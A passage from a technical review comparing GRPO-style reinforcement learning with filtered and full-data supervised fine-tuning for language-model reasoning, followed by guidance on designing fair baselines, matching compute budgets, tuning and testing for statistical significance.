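The variant that comes closest to GRPO overall is a policy gradient with simpler weights. It lowers the probability of incorrect answers, so it isn't full-data or filtered SFT in the usual sense. Its scores are good evidence that GRPO's exact weights don't matter much, at least on GSM8K. On Countdown, however, the 1.5B model scored 5.5 points lower with constant weights than with GRPO, a gap with a standard error of about two points.

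Samineni and colleagues compared GRPO on Countdown with filtered SFT, which trains only on correct responses. Filtered SFT scored 18 points lower than GRPO with the 1.5B model but six points higher with the 0.5B model. With a 3B Llama model, the two methods were within a point of each other. Each result comes from a single run, so it is hard to know how much of this is luck.

The zeros for incorrect-only training are compatible with the results of Zhu and colleagues because the starting points were very different. Lowering the probability of an incorrect response spreads that probability over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already are. On MATH, many of those alternatives were correct, but on Countdown the untrained models almost never succeeded, so the probability mostly went to other wrong answers. The gradients from correct and incorrect responses still agree on average,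 but with so few successes the average is tiny. Training on a single correct response moves the model directly in that average direction, whereas incorrect-only training has to recover the direction from many updates that nearly cancel.

### Filtered SFT on samples drawn once

When teams use RFT as a baseline, most sample from the base model once instead of resampling at every step. Chaudhry tested this version on a synthetic task in which the model starts with a range of integers, applies several filters and transformations, and reports a statistic such as the median of what is left. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, using three random seeds per condition.

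Chaudhry used three sets of prompts. The easy set has 100 problems that the base model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set has 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems. The curated set keeps the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, which makes GRPO's initial filter explicit. For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 responses per prompt. GRPO ran for 300 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, for a total of 19,200 rollouts, the same number as RFT on the easy and mixed sets.

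The scores below are accuracy on 300 new problems, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | Rollouts, RFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 19,200 each |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 19,200 each |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 14,016 and 19,200 |

Chaudhry registered hypotheses and a criterion for success before training anything, which is rare in this field. But the only registered comparison of GRPO with RFT used the curated prompts, where GRPO had more rollouts. Chaudhry added the two matched comparisons after seeing the test results, but this hardly weakens them because they agree so closely with the registered comparison.

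To make RFT a strong baseline, Chaudhry tried nine settings for each prompt set, or 27 runs in total, but ran GRPO with a single recipe. This favours RFT less than it seems to, because the GRPO recipe came from an earlier paper by Bauer and colleagues on the same task and may already have been tuned there. Chaudhry also chose RFT's settings by accuracy on only 100 validation problems. Each score had a standard error of nearly five points, and almost all the runs scored between 57% and 67%, so the choice of the best setting was partly luck. Still, no setting looked much better than the rest, so more tuning of the same two parameters probably wouldn't have helped RFT much.

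A bigger concern is that RFT barely changed the model's accuracy. It scored between 1.4 points below the base model and 2.3 points above it, so GRPO's lead over RFT is roughly GRPO's entire gain over the base model. One likely reason is that Chaudhry kept every correct response without limiting the number per prompt. Hard problems accounted for 34% of the mixed prompts but only 7.5% of the responses that RFT kept (595 of 7,961). Most of GRPO's gain from training on the mixed and curated sets was on hard problems. After training on the mixed set, it solved 58% of the hard test problems, against 29% for the base model and at most 30% for any version of RFT. Capping the number of responses per prompt would have been an easy fix, and Chaudhry acknowledges that it might narrow the gap.

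Copying GRPO's filter did not help RFT, which scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed ones. Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of the gap. The filter removed 20 of the 34 hard problems because the base model had failed all eight attempts at each. GRPO would also have skipped these problems at first, but it could have used them once the model improved, whereas filtering once before training removes them permanently.

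The experiment did not include SFT on all samples. The pool came from the base model at temperature 1 with no truncation of unlikely tokens, so in theory training on all of it should have left the model unchanged, which would have made it a useful control. RFT made between 1,664 and 6,920 updates on at most 100 prompts, and this much repetition may have done damage that hid a benefit from filtering. If full-data SFT had scored 60%, for example, that would have shown that filtering added several points and that the training recipe caused the damage.

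Two controls give some idea of what happens without a useful reward. Both used GRPO on the mixed prompts with one seed each.

| Reward | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 42.5 |
| Random | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| Any explicit final answer, right or wrong | 63.7 | 60.3 |
| Correct answer | 78.7 | about 77 |

A random reward is the online counterpart of the null control, because its average effect on the model is also zero, yet accuracy fell by almost 20 points. At this learning rate, noise alone can do a lot of damage, and unlike in SFT on a fixed pool, nothing pulls the model back to where it started. Samineni and colleagues cite earlier reports that random rewards can improve Qwen models, and explain them by saying that GRPO's exact weights are unimportant. That doesn't follow, because their own method still used a verifier to decide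 which answers to make more or less likely, and a random reward gets that wrong half the time.

RFT raised accuracy on sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but the format reward, which the model received just for stating a final answer, raised it to 60%. A paper that reported only sampled accuracy could easily have credited RFT's correctness filter with a gain that came from tidier answers.

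GRPO also made responses longer, and Chaudhry scored any response that reached 4,352 tokens as wrong. Even if every cut-off RFT response had been right and every cut-off GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a harder set of problems outside the training range, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's responses, so those scores don't show which method is better on such problems. Samineni and colleagues attribute such lengthening to GRPO dividing each response's loss by its length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers. That can't be the only cause, because Chaudhry's version of GRPO doesn't divide by each response's length.

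### SFT on everything an RL run would see

Hou and colleagues came closest to comparing full-data SFT with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight rollouts for each. One of their SFT datasets had 15,000 correct rollouts, another had 39,000 correct rollouts, and a third had 138,000 rollouts, including incorrect ones. The smallest had one correct rollout for each of the roughly 10,000 problems that GRPO solved at least once.

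Hou and colleagues tested the models on twelve reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics. The base model averaged 33.8 and GRPO 43.8. SFT on the largest dataset averaged 43.7, and none of the other datasets matched GRPO. The team describes the score from the 39,000 correct rollouts as only slightly lower. So most of the improvement came from having several correct rollouts per problem, and the incorrect ones added a little more.

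The larger set seems to help because the model sees more varied rollouts, and not only because it allows more updates. Three passes over the 39,000 correct rollouts took nearly as much computation as one pass over all 138,000, but gave a worse result on general reasoning.

The rollouts could help because there are more of them or because wrong answers are useful in some special way. To separate these explanations, Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the incorrect rollouts with new correct ones. The average score went from 43.7 to 43.4. This is only weak evidence that volume matters and correctness doesn't, because the change affected just 7% of the dataset and left almost 89,000 incorrect rollouts in place. A test that small could have missed a clear advantage for correct rollouts. The difference between the two scores also has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the test questions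 alone, and the team trained each model only once.

Replacing all the traces did make a difference in another experiment. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) compared SFT on 19,000 correct reasoning traces with SFT on 19,000 incorrect ones for the same prompts. Both helped a great deal, but training on the incorrect traces gave scores 5% to 10% lower across the benchmarks. If replacing every trace lowers scores by up to ten points, replacing 7% of them might lower scores by well under one point. The tests also differed, since these benchmarks included competition mathematics and Hou and colleagues measured reasoning in other subjects. Both results could therefore be right.

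The incorrect rollouts may also have contained much valid reasoning. One language model judged the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 82% of a sample of them, and another did so in 91%. This fits Tian and colleagues' explanation for their own results, that failed attempts contain many valid steps.

### Whose rollouts were they?

The score of 43.7 came from rollouts written by the GRPO-trained model itself. When a different model, Qwen3-14B, wrote them, SFT did much worse.

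| Training data | Written by the GRPO-trained model | Written by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 correct rollouts | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| About 138,000 rollouts, correct and incorrect | 43.7 | 36.7 |

The optimum of full-data SFT is the behaviour policy, which here is the GRPO-trained model, so a large enough dataset should bring the student close to that model's score. The student scored 43.7 and the GRPO-trained model scored 43.8. The copy wouldn't be exact, because the team fixed the share of correct rollouts to match GRPO's training record. More rollouts give a more accurate copy, which is a simple explanation for the benefit of volume. Because those rollouts came from a model already trained with GRPO, SFT matched reinforcement learning by distilling its result, and the experiment gives no evidence that SFT could have replaced it.

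When SFT used Qwen3-14B's rollouts, nine times as much data raised its score by only 1.8 points and left it seven points behind GRPO. Mixing rollouts from Qwen3-14B and the GRPO-trained model worked better, and the best mixture, with 90% from the GRPO-trained model, reached 44.4. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning, but the lead over GRPO was 0.6 points, about one standard error, and they picked the best of several mixtures. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture led GRPO by 0.1 points.

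Some of these differences may have little to do with reasoning. After SFT on 15,000 of Qwen3-14B's rollouts, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below random guessing, so the scoring script must have missed most of the answers, as it seems to have done in Tian and colleagues' experiment. SFT on the same number of rollouts from the GRPO-trained model scored 19.4%, and GRPO scored 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+ account for about three quarters of GRPO's lead over SFT on either of the small datasets.

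Hou and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that more rollouts expose the model to more of the rare methods. They had a language model label the methods used in each rollout and found 138, most of them rare. One rollout per problem covered 101 methods often enough to count, while eight covered 132. Models trained on more rollouts also used the rare methods more often in the tests. When the team removed rollouts with rare methods from training, the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used such methods fell from 108 to 40. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the team labelled all the answers, the drop of 68 is about half a percentage point, much smaller than the gaps between these models.

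They support the explanation with a proof for a one-layer model on problems that each have many valid methods. In the proof, SFT generalises to methods that are common in its data but not to rare ones, while reinforcement learning generalises to all of them. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The SFT data are constructed to favour one method, whereas the model starts out equally likely to use any method and reinforcement learning rewards them all equally. A pretrained model is more likely to use some methods than others, and *RL's Razor* predicts that reinforcement learning would largely preserve those differences.

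### Why the results disagree

Leaving aside the distilled rollouts, these are GRPO's leads over training on correct responses only.

| Experiment | Source of the correct responses | Training prompts | GRPO's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | current model, every iteration | about 860,000 | 4.0 over RAFT, 0.2 over RAFT++ |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH | current model, every step | 7,500 | 2.2 |
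| Samineni and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | current model, every step | about 7,500 (GSM8K), 8,000 (Countdown) | 3.3 on GSM8K, 17.9 on Countdown |
| Chaudhry, iterated RFT | refreshed over three rounds | 73 | 7.7 |
| Chaudhry, ordinary RFT | base model, once | 73 to 100 | 8.4 to 10.9 |

Apart from Countdown, online RL's lead is small when filtered SFT keeps resampling and large when it doesn't. This makes sense in theory, because filtered SFT raises a lower bound on reward that is exact only while the model still matches the policy that generated the samples. Resampling makes the bound exact again and also supplies more correct answers to hard prompts. Chaudhry tested this by splitting RFT into three rounds of 64 samples per prompt, drawing the later rounds from the improved model. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The estimate is rough, because the iterated version also made 18%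 more updates, and scoring the same model on a different computer could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The iterated version also sampled only three times, compared with 300 for GRPO.

The number of prompts probably also matters. Xiong and colleagues' models would have needed about 840 iterations to see every problem once, so they had little chance to memorise any. In Chaudhry's mixed set, four passes over the filtered pool gave an average of 335 training examples per solvable problem, and most of these examples were for problems the model could already solve.

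Failed responses seem to matter most on Countdown. For the 1.5B model, adding them with a negative weight closed 12 points of the 18-point gap between correct-only training and GRPO. On ordinary mathematics problems, leaving them out lowered single-attempt accuracy only slightly, but it reduced the variety of solutions, which hurt performance when the model had many attempts. Filtered SFT will therefore tend to look better in a comparison that reports only one attempt per problem than in one that allows 256.

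The small number of rollouts can't easily explain Chaudhry's result. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, correct-only training was ahead early on, and GRPO needed more than 100 iterations, or about 410,000 rollouts, to overtake it. Chaudhry's runs stopped at 19,200 rollouts, when we might have expected RFT to be ahead. The two counts aren't strictly comparable because the learning rates and batch sizes were very different, but the fixed pool and its shortage of hard problems are more likely causes. Running RFT on the same 100 prompts, with new samples at every step and a cap on responses per prompt, would test both explanations.

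## How to design a comparison that isolates the method

Chaudhry's GRPO runs clearly beat RFT. But the two methods differed in how often they drew new samples, how they balanced the prompts and whether they used failed responses, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Adding intermediate arms that change one thing at a time can avoid this problem. For a method that starts from a fixed pool, six arms are usually enough.

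### The six arms

Suppose a stronger model writes eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and 3,200 of the 8,000 responses pass a verifier. The new method trains on all 8,000 responses and gives the failed ones negative weights.

| Arm | Training samples | Score, % | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 56 | | |
| Full-data SFT | 8,000 | 64 | +8 | exposure to the pool |
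| SFT on a random subset | 3,200 | 62 | −2 | loss of data |
| Filtered SFT | 3,200 | 66 | +4 | selection |
| Filtered SFT, at most three responses per prompt | 2,000 | 68 | +2 | better balance between prompts, minus the data lost |
| New method | 8,000 | 71 | +3 | what the method adds |

The new method gains 15 points over the base model, but 8 of them come from imitating the stronger model without using the reward. Comparison with the random subset shows that selection gains 4 points and the smaller dataset loses 2, so filtering adds only 2 points to full-data SFT. A team that can sample about 20,000 responses, enough for 8,000 to pass the filter, might recover much of the loss from the smaller dataset. The cap on responses per prompt adds 2 more points, which leaves 3 for the method itself, a fifth of the total. A paper that used only filtered SFT without the cap as its baseline would have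 reported a 5-point gain for the method.

The changes add up to 15 by construction, so the sum is no evidence that the attribution is right. The size of each change also depends on the order of the steps. The cap helps filtered SFT here, but it might do nothing for a method that already gives easy prompts less weight.

The cap matters because the filter shifts the training set towards easy prompts.

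| Prompts | Responses that pass | Share of the pool | Share of the filtered set | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy | 7 of 8 | 30% | 66% | 45% |
| 300 medium | 3 of 8 | 30% | 28% | 45% |
| 200 hard | 1 of 8 | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 200 unsolved | 0 of 8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The cap also discards 1,200 correct responses, which may hide part of its benefit. Weighting each response to an easy prompt by three sevenths gives the same balance as the cap but keeps all 3,200 responses in the training set.

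The random subset covers the prompts about as evenly as the pool does, while the filtered set favors easier prompts, so the 4-point gain from selection combines the effect of correct responses with the effect of easier prompts. Separating the two effects requires another control, which draws responses at random but keeps the filtered set's count for each prompt: seven for each easy prompt, three for each medium prompt and one for each hard prompt that was solved. About 69% of those responses would be correct, compared with 40% in the ordinary random subset. A paper needs this control only if it makes a claim about correctness itself.

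A random subset also contains some responses that pass, which shrinks the difference between it and the filtered set. If scores rise in proportion to the share of passing responses, filtered SFT's lead over the random subset is 60% of the gap between passing and failing responses when the pass rate is 40%, but only 10% of it when the pass rate is 90%. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which uses a language-model judge to filter training tasks for coding agents, built its control from rejected tasks instead. One of its three sources had too few rejected tasks, so 31.5% of that source's control tasks came from the accepted set, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the effect of selection look smaller. A control made only of rejects tests whether the filter separates good data from bad, while a random subset comes closer to testing whether filtering beats not filtering.

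### Which budgets to match

It is impossible to match everything, because the quantities depend on each other:

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{samples}}{\text{batch size}} \qquad\qquad \text{tokens} = \text{epochs} \times \text{samples} \times \text{average length}$$

Filtering changes the number of samples and usually their average length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across six mathematics benchmarks in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Suppose passing responses in the invented pool average 400 tokens, failing ones average 600, and each batch has 32 samples.

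| Arm | Samples | Epochs | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data SFT | 8,000 | 2 | 500 | 8.3 million |
| Filtered SFT, same epochs | 3,200 | 2 | 200 | 2.6 million |
| Filtered SFT, same updates | 3,200 | 5 | 500 | 6.4 million |
| Filtered SFT, same tokens | 3,200 | 6.5 | 650 | 8.3 million |

Matching the number of updates can still leave a comparison unfair, because the model repeats the filtered data more often, and repetition can have a very large effect. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates. One epoch on 51,200 reasoning traces gave an average accuracy of 17%, while 32 epochs on 1,600 traces gave 39%. Much of the difference probably came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, which models did about 89% of the time after 32 epochs but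 only 24% after one.

The same team also compared correct with incorrect traces at a fixed 6,400 updates. Increasing the number of epochs from one to 16 raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 20 to 25 points. Accuracy differed by at most six points between correct and incorrect traces, and was higher with the incorrect ones. Filtered SFT with five epochs could therefore beat full-data SFT with two through repetition alone. A random subset of 3,200 samples can match the filtered set in size, epochs and updates, so it is a better control for selection than the full dataset.

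The right budget to match depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to match | What will still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Selected responses are better training data than average ones | samples, epochs, updates | tokens |
| Filtering this pool is worthwhile | the pool and the tuning effort | samples, epochs, updates, tokens |
| A new loss learns more from the same data | prompts, samples, epochs, updates | the loss |
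| A method makes better use of sampled responses | prompts and rollouts | updates, training tokens |
| A method is cheaper | generated tokens or computing time | almost everything else |

Quantities that aren't matched can differ widely between methods. In Chaudhry's experiment, with 19,200 rollouts each, RFT trained on 47.2 million tokens of responses to easy prompts and GRPO on 12.4 million. On the mixed prompts, RFT trained on 15.9 million and GRPO on 23.0 million. Both comparisons are fair tests of what each method does with its rollouts, but neither could support a claim about training compute.

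Which method wins can depend on whether the budget is set in updates, tokens or training time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward that scores each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. After equal numbers of updates, the model trained with this reward was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO. But the continuations took 91% of the generated tokens. With equal tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates while the other method made 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, its lead was only 7.8 points, because generating a token takes less time than training on one. Filtering also uses compute that is easy to overlook, since someone has to generate the 4,800 responses that filtered SFT discards.

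### Equal tuning and a shared pool

Equal tuning means every arm gets the same number of trials, the same validation problems and the same rule for choosing its best trial. The learning rate can differ between arms, because the best rate for one loss may be poor for another.

A poorly tuned baseline can account for most of a method's reported gain. Limozin, Durech and colleagues re-examined several methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning in one stage in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The reported score of one method, SRFT, was 55.9, which was 7.6 points above a reproduction of its SFT baseline. Training the baseline with a higher learning rate and smaller batches reduced that lead to 2.1 points.

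*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity when comparing ordinary SFT with a variant that clips large updates. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary SFT scored 54.4 on an instruction-following test, while the variant scored 71.3 or 73.0, depending on its learning rate. Reducing ordinary SFT's rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶, with the same batch size, raised its score to 68.9 and lowered its competition mathematics score by less than a point. Reinforcement learning baselines should be tuned just as carefully. Singh and colleagues found a small, repeatable gain from choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty, but plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate scored within half a point of their method.

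The rule for choosing among hyperparameter settings matters as much as the number of settings tried. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a model to use software tools and measured how much of its other abilities survived. One SFT setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than another, a difference of one example on the 97-example test, but 9.27 points higher on the other abilities. A team that tuned SFT only for the new task would have picked the setting that caused more forgetting, and might then have concluded that SFT causes severe forgetting. Joshi and colleagues instead add the change in tool-use score to the change in the other abilities and pick the setting with the highest sum, both for SFT and for the method they compare it with.

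Using the same selection rule for every method gives full-data SFT a little reward information, because the team uses the verifier to choose SFT's learning rate and stopping point. This seems acceptable, since the reward influences a few settings but not the choice or weight of any training sample, and an untuned control would be worse.

Software can also put one arm of a comparison at a disadvantage. Limozin and colleagues found that a bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training library, made it ignore all but the first part of each batch under certain memory-saving settings. Fixing it, along with a smaller bug in how another library averaged the loss, raised an SFT baseline from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran in a library that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger bug weakened only the SFT baseline. RIFT and its baselines also ran in different libraries. Setting all the weights to one is a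 simple check for any method that fits the weighted form of the loss, because its code should then reproduce full-data SFT.

All the arms should also draw on the same pool of responses, because who wrote a response can matter apart from its content. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) had either GPT-4.1 or the student, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite the same set of responses to express a trait such as concern for animals. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the trait more strongly than training on the student's own, but lowered the student's accuracy on science questions more. A stronger teacher's rewrites also lowered accuracy, while a larger Qwen model's lowered it about as little as the student's own, so similarity to the student seems to matter more than the teacher's ability. An experiment that compares SFT on a teacher's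 responses with reinforcement learning on the student's own therefore changes both the method and the author. If the new method needs fresh samples, filtered SFT should get them too.

### Testing with a different measure

The reward model used to select training responses makes a poor final test, because a model trained on high-scoring responses will usually score well even if those responses are no better. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's errors are normally distributed and contribute equally to the variation in its scores. Half of the selected responses' advantage in score is then error. Training mostly averages away random errors, but if the reward model consistently scores long answers too highly, the trained model learns to write long answers. This can raise the scores of both filtered SFT and the new method, but not those of full-data SFT.

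Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used a separate judge in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with four methods, including PPO and DPO. Llama-3.1-70B then rated the models' answers for qualities including factual accuracy, safety and conciseness, on prompts both like and unlike those in training. Human raters checked 1,920 of the judgements and agreed with 98.4% of those on safety. Llama-3.1-70B also drafted some of the reference answers it judged the models against, so it may have favoured those answers, but that would have affected every method.

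A verifier can cause the same problem through its rules for extracting answers. Singh and colleagues first used a verifier that accepted the last number in a response if it found no boxed answer, and their models gradually stopped boxing answers. On a test that required boxes, this change in format would have looked like a loss of mathematical ability. A stricter verifier prevented the change without lowering accuracy.

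### How small a difference can a test detect?

If a model answers 70% of 300 problems correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 300}$, or 2.6 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 3.7 points, so it must exceed about seven points to be significant at the 5% level. In the invented example, only the 8-point gain from exposure would be significant, and only narrowly, so the method's own 3-point gain could be due to chance.

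A paired test is more sensitive because it uses the fact that both models answered the same problems. Suppose that capped filtered SFT solves 204 of the 300 problems and the new method solves 213. They agree on most of them, but the new method alone solves $b = 24$ and filtered SFT alone solves $c = 15$. With $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{24 + 15 - 81/300}}{300} = 2.1 \text{ points}$$

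That is much smaller than 3.7 but still too large to reliably detect a 3-point difference. The team would need about 1,100 problems with a paired test, or 3,700 without one, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Averaging over several sampled answers to each problem also makes smaller differences detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the noise from sampling answers from the noise due to the choice of problems, and averaging reduces only the first. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired test can detect differences of about 11 points and a paired test about 8. Pairing and averaging together lower this to between 2 and 4 points. For a quick check of a published result, Wang suggests using the standard error of one model's score as an estimate of the paired standard error of the difference.

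Very small tests need many repeats. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and found an average score of 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs that differed only in the random seed for sampling. The Open-RS models add reinforcement learning to that model, and their developers had reported large gains on this and other tests. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size. Changing the hardware also changed the same model's score by up to 8%, so all arms of a comparison should run on the same machines.

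None of this covers variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt requested, so part of the drop may have been a formatting failure. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the number of training runs per arm needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ is about

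$$2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40. But three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, and other set-ups vary less. Chaudhry's RFT runs had a standard deviation of about one point, though all the seeds shared one set of samples, which hides some of the variation. A team should therefore draw a new random subset for each seed. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that seeds and the choice of test items caused variation of similar size, and warns that even averages over three seeds need a paired test.

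Noise can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a size-matched control for a filter that scores how much checking and backtracking a reasoning trace contains. SFT on all 62,562 traces scored 69.5, SFT on the 15,607 traces the filter ranked highest also scored 69.5, and SFT on 15,607 random traces scored 69.0. They conclude that selection did nothing. But each score comes from one run, and by their own estimate of seed variation, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 6 points, so selection could have raised or lowered the score by five points without this comparison revealing it.

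To claim that two arms are equal, a team should choose a margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval falls inside it. Singh and colleagues did this with a margin of one or two points. They also gave the arms of each study the same prompts for a given seed, to compare the arms seed by seed. They still needed 54 and 60 seeds to confirm gains of 1.7 and 0.8 points from prompt selection. Few teams can run that many, so it makes sense to name one main comparison before training, usually the new method against the best filtered SFT, and to use most of the runs for it.

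### Is full-data SFT just a weak opponent?

Full-data SFT is a control for exposure to the data, similar to the placebo in a drug trial. Beating it doesn't show that a new method is better than existing ones, just as beating a placebo doesn't show that a drug is better than the existing treatment. Because full-data SFT trains the model to imitate wrong answers too, a researcher might choose it as an easy baseline to make a new method look good. This is a fair objection to any paper whose main result is a win over full-data SFT.

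The existing method to beat is the strongest filtered SFT the team can build, with a tuned threshold, a cap or weights to balance the prompts, and its own best number of epochs. Full-data SFT sometimes beats filtered SFT, as full-data cloning did on Atari, and then it also becomes the method to beat. The team should use validation problems to choose the better of the two.

The full-data arm is uninformative for some response pools. If experts wrote every response and nearly all of them pass the filter, full-data and filtered SFT train on almost the same data. Random subsets of different sizes are more useful in that case because they show whether the model needs more data. If only 80 of 8,000 responses pass, full-data SFT trains almost entirely on failures, and a random subset of the same size as the filtered set would contain about one correct response.

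Online reinforcement learning has no fixed pool of samples for SFT. The team can create one by sampling from the starting model, but shouldn't use the trained model's rollouts, because SFT would then copy behavior the model had already learned through reinforcement learning, as it did in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

Full-data SFT is a worse baseline when the pool contains harmful outputs. The result would mostly reflect how harmful the pool is, and the damage may spread, since de la Fuente and Conmy note that training on a narrow behaviour can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. A safer design removes the harmful responses from every arm and uses the rest as the pool. If the method needs the harmful responses, a better comparison is SFT on the whole pool with each response labelled, as in conditional training.

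### What to report about the SFT arm

A reader should be able to tell which "SFT" a paper means and rebuild it. For the full-data arm in the invented example, this would be enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responses | 8 for each of 1,000 prompts, written by a named stronger model |
| Sampling | temperature 1, no truncation of unlikely tokens, limit of 2,048 tokens |
| Selection | none; 40% pass the verifier, and cut-off responses stay in |
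| Loss | equal weight on every response token, prompt masked, end-of-response token included |
| Training | 2 epochs, 500 updates, batches of 32, 8.3 million tokens, same code as the other arms |
| Tuning | 9 settings, chosen by accuracy on 500 validation problems, as for every arm |
| Test | 1,100 new problems, 4 answers each, 5 training seeds |
| Answer format | share of answers cut off or unreadable, for each arm |

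Small omissions from such a list can matter a lot. Chaudhry's original RFT recipe didn't train the end-of-response token, and 36% of validation answers then hit the length limit, so Chaudhry fixed the recipe and restarted the whole sweep. Teams should also publish each model's result on every test problem, because others need those results to run a paired test.
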